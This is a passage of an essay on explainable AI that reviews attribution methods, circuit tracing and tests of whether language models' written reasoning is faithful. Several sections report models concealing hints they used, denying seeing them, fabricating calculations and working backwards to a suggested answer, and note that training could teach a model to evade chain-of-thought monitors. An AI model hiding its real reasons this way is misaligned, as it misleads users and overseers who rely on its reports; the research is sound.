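The second row is the most worrying because a network that was almost perfect by the usual measure was wrong more than a third of the time when the decision depended on distance. In the ordinary data, people who didn't qualify usually failed several conditions, so a program that knew only four of the six could reach 98.95% accuracy.

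Steging and colleagues then applied SHAP and LIME. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP exposed the problem, because sex and type of patient were missing from its top 20 inputs and distance scored no higher than the irrelevant inputs. The network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases had learned that distance and type of patient matter but not how they combine. SHAP gave both inputs high scores, so the network appeared to have learned the condition. LIME's explanations did not contradict SHAP's, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

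Readable models can fail in the same way. In *The XAI paradox*, Steging, Schomaker and Verheij trained decision trees on problems with two conditions. The trees were right at least 98.5% of the time overall, but less than a third of the time on special tests of one of the conditions. A person could in principle find the missing condition by reading the tree, if it was small enough. For a network, the special tests revealed the missing condition when the explanations did not. But these tests require someone to know which conditions the model should have learned, which a benefits office would know but a hospital looking for unknown risk factors would not.

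Planted rules can test an explanation only if the model has adopted them. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, four larger models followed between 88% and 97% of the planted rules, but the smallest followed only 34%. An explanation of the smallest model that left out a planted rule might therefore be correct, because the model may not have been following that rule.

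### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that even with better methods, an explanation that matched everything the black box computes would be a readable model that could replace it, and any other explanation would be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users cannot tell in which cases.

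The objection to imperfect explanations is strong when the explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model of the whole black box. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that if a surrogate is wrong about some cases, a change in the mix of cases can make its errors much more common while the black box works as well as before. Suppose a surrogate is wrong about all self-employed applicants and no one else. It agrees with the black box 90% of the time at a branch where 10% of applicants are self-employed, but only 50% at a branch where half are. The paper recommends using a collection of explanations instead of one, which helps if the explanations disagree with each other about self-employed applicants, but not if they all make the same mistake.

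The claim that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary is weaker, because an explanation can be exactly right without covering the whole model. The explanation "This applicant's missed payment guarantees a refusal, whatever the other entries are" could be perfectly faithful but give no information about applicants who pay on time. Létoffé and colleagues describe methods that look for the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee an output in this way. For this applicant, the missed payment is one such set and the lack of regular income is another. These methods require a proof that the guarantee holds for every possible value of the other inputs, which is very hard to produce for a large network.

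The dilemma matters most when a readable model performs just as well. In the heart attack survey, the EBM had an AUC of 0.843 and the best of ten models had 0.844. A difference this small gives little reason to use an opaque model and then argue about its explanations.

### Rules that people can revise

Zerilli would accept an imperfect account if it predicted new decisions well. Müller and colleagues try to build such an account with a program called CoBoT, which treats the black box as a scientist would treat nature. They aim for what van Fraassen called empirical adequacy, and follow him in letting people choose among adequate theories by how useful they are. CoBoT studies one case at a time:

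1. It gets the black box's answer, and uses LIME or integrated gradients to choose the few inputs that mattered most.
2. It looks for an existing rule about those inputs that covers the case. A rule is a box, such as "length between 0.4 and 0.5 and weight between 0.6 and 0.8".
3. If no box covers the case, it makes a new one and merges it with nearby boxes that have the same answer where it can.
4. If a box covers the case but has the wrong answer, it breaks up that box and builds new ones that fit all the cases so far.

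One test used a network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes. After 1,671 cases and 328 revisions, CoBoT had 72 boxes, which matched the network's answer on 87% of new cases. With LIME and up to four inputs per box, it needed 13 boxes and matched the network on 98% of them. LIME did badly on a breast cancer dataset, where it found no supporting inputs for 56% of the cases.

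Revision partly answers Rudin's objection, because users can find and correct errors. But CoBoT relies on LIME or integrated gradients to decide which inputs mattered, so it inherits their mistakes. It also needs the network to choose the inputs for each new case, so it cannot replace the network. A theory that matches the abalone network well may still describe abalone poorly, because the network itself was right only 64% of the time.

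### Using explanations to improve a readable model

People can also use an explanation to find ideas to test. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used the records of 220,341 Scottish patients aged 50 or over to predict who would have a fall or a related injury within a year. They trained a random survival forest, an opaque model, and used SHAP to find out how it used each input. They then applied what they learned to a Cox model, a readable formula in which each term raises or lowers a patient's risk by a fixed factor.

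Based on SHAP, the researchers dropped 15 of the 59 inputs, used curves instead of straight lines for age, frailty, body mass index and local deprivation, and let the effect of age depend on conditions such as stroke. The Cox model's concordance rose from 0.715 to 0.719. Concordance, which is similar to AUC, is the share of pairs of patients in which the one who fell sooner had the higher predicted risk. The revised model ranked four more pairs in every 1,000 correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of one to seven.

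With all 409 available inputs as the starting point, concordance rose from 0.713 to 0.722, and the number of fitted values in the formula fell from 423 to 129. The shorter formula is probably the greater benefit because it is easier to check.

Rudin's dilemma does not apply here. If SHAP had misdescribed the forest, it might have led the researchers to a bad suggestion, but the results on the test patients would have shown that the suggestion didn't help. The final Cox model can be read without SHAP or the forest. Rudin accepts black boxes as a step in exploring data. However, the result doesn't show that SHAP's scores were faithful, because an unfaithful score can still lead to a useful suggestion.

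### Tracing the computation inside a network

Attribution methods such as SHAP mostly don't examine the network's internal parts. Researchers can instead study those parts, form a hypothesis about which ones produce an output, and test it by changing them while the network runs.

Suppose one unit in the loan network detects a missed payment, another detects a lack of regular income, and a third signals "refuse" if either detector is active. For an applicant with both problems, switching off one detector would leave the refusal in place, and switching off both would reverse it. If the network instead refused only applicants with both problems, switching off either detector would reverse the refusal. These tests distinguish the two rules, which SHAP could not do. They also show why testing parts one at a time is not enough. In real language models, too, another part sometimes takes over when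 researchers switch one off.

This comes closer than the other methods to a causal or mechanistic explanation. The clearest example is the bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse transformer, because they used it to predict mistakes that the model then made. A rationalisation would be unlikely to predict a new mistake correctly.

Ordinary language models are harder to interpret because a single unit usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the units' activity as a combination of "features", each responding to something more specific, such as mentions of Texas. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used this approach to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers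 replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

That is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. But the features come from the second network, which only approximates the first, so Rudin's worry about imperfect copies still applies, though less strongly. Intervening on the original model can confirm a particular step, but it can't show that the features include everything that mattered.

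Attribution scores for features need the same checks. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to such features in a task that involved classifying text as positive or negative, then changed the features and measured the effects. SHAP did not reliably show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Some simpler scores seemed to match the measured effects in one run, but none of these matches persisted across repeated runs. The study covered only a few features at one position in the text, so it could have missed a modest relationship.

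The main limitation is coverage. The Anthropic team got satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even a short prompt took a few hours of work. Gao and colleagues' circuits came from small models built to be readable. The SHAP study, from October 2026, was limited to a few features in one task. Tracing can therefore explain particular steps in particular answers, but these results do not come close to explaining a whole language model. A hospital could not use tracing to check every warning from a model like NYUTron, though it might be worth the effort for a warning that had led to serious harm.

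## Checking the reasons a language model gives

NYUTron outputs only a risk. A general-purpose language model such as Claude or GPT can read the same discharge note, predict that the patient will return, and give several falls and some missed appointments as the main reasons. A user can ask for these reasons after the answer (a self-explanation), or the model can write out its reasoning first (a chain of thought). Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. Both kinds of text are easy to read, but neither necessarily describes how the model reached its answer.

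### Why the text can differ from the computation

A language model produces one token at a time. It runs its input through all its layers to choose each token, and only the chosen token appears in the text. When a user asks for reasons afterwards, the model writes them in the same way. An accurate report is possible because later tokens can draw on some of the numbers computed for earlier ones. But the model learned to explain things largely by imitating explanations people wrote, which describe how people do a task.

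In a chain of thought, each written step becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 68. It writes "47 × 60 = 2,820" and "47 × 8 = 376", then adds the two to get 3,196. If the answer depends on these steps, changing 376 to 386 should change the answer to 3,206. Now suppose the prompt also contains "answer key: 3,196". The model could copy that number and write the same two steps to fit it. The two texts would be identical, so a reader couldn't tell which one was a rationalisation.

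### How Claude added 36 and 59

The most direct test is to compare the method a model describes with its internal computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) includes such a comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had to add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

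When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method shows that 95 is correct, but it isn't the computation the researchers traced inside the model. A teacher who believed the description would look for forgotten carries when Claude got a sum wrong, even though the traced computation has no carrying step.

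In two other examples, the model wrote out its reasoning. For a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not work out directly. It claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation. In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the reasoning led to those instead.

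These cases show that the mismatch happens, but not how often. Tracing is too slow to find out how often it does, so researchers also use tests that they can run thousands of times.

### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced such a test in 2023. They added cues to their prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) adds that reasoning models sometimes even denied seeing a hint they had used.

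Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

This gave 10,276 cases for the third step. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them overall, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered a great deal:

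| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag beside the question gives the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The rates also depend on how acknowledgements are judged. For the table, another language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure, which accepted any matching keyword before turning to other judges, raised the overall rate from the table's figure to 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. But a model may well write "the professor says B" and then present its answer as the result of its own working. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, compared with 39% in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's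 hints were more explicit. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used.

Users who see only the final answer miss most of these acknowledgements. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for hint-related keywords in the reasoning and in the final answer separately. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, and in neither place in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 final answers.

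The test can also make a model look worse than it is. Some switches happen by chance. If a model chooses the hinted option for 10 questions in 100 without mentioning the hint, but would choose the same option for 5 of them without any hint, only about 5 cases are suspicious. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises another objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to consider option B first, and the model might then choose B because of the argument it writes out. Its account would be incomplete but not false. Such an omission can still matter. If a hospital's model lowers a patient's risk because the note says "the consultant expects no problems", a doctor who reads only about blood pressure and age cannot tell that the model has repeated a colleague's opinion.

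### Cutting and altering the written steps

A second kind of test changes the reasoning but not the question. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two simple versions, which either replace all of the reasoning with "..." or insert a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the model's answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the reasoning.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where the answer settles. They cut each chain after each successive sentence and forced the model to answer immediately. They kept only the chains that clearly affected the answer. Typically, the model went from low confidence to its final answer in a single sentence, often long before the chain ended. This happened after 13% to 23% of the text for Gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Much of the text after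 that sentence looked like careful checking but didn't change the answer.

They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems, raising or lowering each by up to 5. The share of answers that survived was:

| Numbers altered | Before the answer settled | After it settled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier steps evidently matter more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers altered the later text, the model could still read the intact earlier part. The answers to these problems are also numbers, so altering the earlier part may have done some of its damage by changing the answer itself. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found a related problem in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which tend to repeat X when a chain ends with "The answer is X" instead of recalculating it from the steps. So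 if the answer stays the same after a step is corrupted, that step may still have been useful when the model first wrote it.

The later checking may still be genuine. Scalena and colleagues located the turning point in hindsight, so if a check had found a mistake and changed the answer, the turning point would have come after that check. However, the researchers could recognise from the network's internal activity when an answer had settled. Stopping there shortened the chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy, so most of the checks were probably unnecessary.

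### Hints that take work to decode

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model cannot do the task without it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a theoretical account of when this happens. A transformer has to write down some of its steps when a task needs more successive steps than a single pass allows. If one pass is enough, erasing the written reasoning does not make the model worse at the task.

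Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in 2025 by encoding hints. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A simple hint states the wrong answer. A coded hint might give that answer as (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and 2 stands for option C. For each model, the researchers used 60 questions it could usually answer without help, so that they wouldn't mistake guessing for following the hint.

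All 11 models followed simple hints without mentioning them, and did so more often than chance would explain. The excess was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 3 for gpt-oss-120b. With coded hints, the excess fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most of the others. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, though it was tested with a different kind of coded hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many coded hints, but its reasoning almost always showed the decoding.

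This is reassuring for people who monitor written reasoning to catch a model planning something complicated and harmful. It is less reassuring for a hospital, because a model doesn't have to decode a remark like "the consultant expects no problems".

The apparent difficulty of a hint also doesn't reliably show whether a model needs to write out the steps to decode it. One set of hints required multiplying numbers of up to five digits and finding the remainder after division by 4. Writing out the steps raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points, compared with 44 to 56 for GPT-5.5. The task has a shortcut because only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder. Models mostly wrote out their decoding even when they didn't need to. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that this is a habit from training, and warn that training a model to get past a monitor could remove it.

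They also tested successive versions of OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After training on worked examples, the model followed 19% of simple hints. Its reasoning often described the conflict, for example by noting that its own calculation gave C but that it would choose B because the data tag indicated B. The next stage trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. It then followed only 15% of hints, but the share of followed hints that it hid rose from 43% to 57%. It would rework the derivation until it reached the hinted answer instead of describing the conflict. These results come from one family of models, so other training methods may have different effects.

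### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Explanations look better when researchers test whether they help people predict what the model will do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed an early version of this test, in which a person reads one answer with its explanation and infers how the model would answer related questions. The test is close to the standard Zerilli set for explaining decisions.

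Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from areas such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most areas, the two cases in a pair were real records that differed in one or two entries. A second model, the predictor, saw the first model's answer to one case and had to predict its answer to the other, first without the explanation and then with it. They measured

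gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. The explanations therefore seem to contain information about the model that would be hard to get from outside it.

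However, about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Each model answered each question only once, so the reversal could have been chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

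The test can expose a false explanation without access to the model's internals, but passing it does not prove that an explanation is faithful. In Zerilli's example, an explanation that cites race could predict a parole model's scores even if the model never used race. The predictors were also language models, and people may learn less from the same text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes an experiment that includes human users.

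### Training models to report on themselves

If models don't learn to describe themselves accurately from human text, developers could train them to do it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models could, which suggests that it was using information about itself. The training worked on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

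Some of this ability may appear without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its answers to 500 prompts with arbitrary words. They then asked it, "What will my first word likely be?" The training included no such questions, but the model had become better at naming the right word. The choice was limited to 50 words, which made the task easier.

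Predicting a word is much simpler than describing the computation behind it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can learn to describe its own internal workings, and whether it can do so better than a different model trained for the same task. One difficulty is that a model can give correct reports without using the internal signal it is describing. For example, if a unit is active whenever the text mentions money, the model could report that the unit is active just because the word "money" is there.

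*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses this problem by changing the model's internal signals during training. If researchers switch the unit off but leave "money" in the text, only a report that depends on the unit will be right. Training this way improved the models' reports, particularly on unfamiliar data. The improvement carried over to other positions in the text, but not to units or layers left out of the training. A doctor who asks why a model flagged a patient needs an account that covers many units at once, and to train a model to give one, researchers would first have to know the right account for many cases.

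### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often cannot say what influenced them. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was almost four times as popular as the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly. In another study, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. They explained that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

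In choice-blindness experiments, people are tricked into explaining choices they did not make. In the first one, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained why. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter secretly swapped the pictures and handed them the face they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that some of those who missed a swap praised features that only the rejected face had, which cannot have caused their choice. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that comparisons of qualities such as certainty and detail found no significant difference between explanations of real and swapped choices. A fluent explanation from a person or a language model is therefore weak evidence that the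 reasons it gives are the real ones.

But the stocking study does not show that people have no insight into their reasons. *Stranger than Fiction* points out that a stocking's position might have made it look brighter. A shopper who said "it was the brightest" would then have been wrong about the stocking but right about why they chose it. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* notes that Nisbett and Wilson themselves doubted people's accounts of why they did something much more than their accounts of what they were thinking or feeling.

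A large study, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), also found that people can be quite accurate about the reasons for their choices. Each participant made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was at least 0.80 for homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who had seen all of a participant's choices were less accurate than the participant, so people were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

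Buckner is therefore right that people are partly opaque to themselves, and it would be unfair to expect a model's reasons to cover everything that affected its answer. Claude can also get a sum right while misdescribing how it added the numbers. But people's mistakes about their own reasons don't make a model's reasons better evidence of what caused its answer. The study of homes and films doesn't show that language models' explanations can be trusted either, since models learn to explain themselves differently from people and their results on the hint tests vary widely.

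Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by comparing shoppers' choices, and the shoppers' explanations would never have revealed it. A hospital can test a language model in a similar way. This is easier than testing a doctor, who would remember seeing the same patient before. The hospital can delete the missed appointments from 500 old notes, run the model on both versions of each note in separate sessions, and compare the predictions. If they hardly differ, it should also delete other entries in combination with the appointments. Otherwise it could wrongly conclude that the appointments don't matter when another entry was enough to produce the same prediction, just as removing one of the loan applicant's two problems would change nothing if the other was enough for a refusal.
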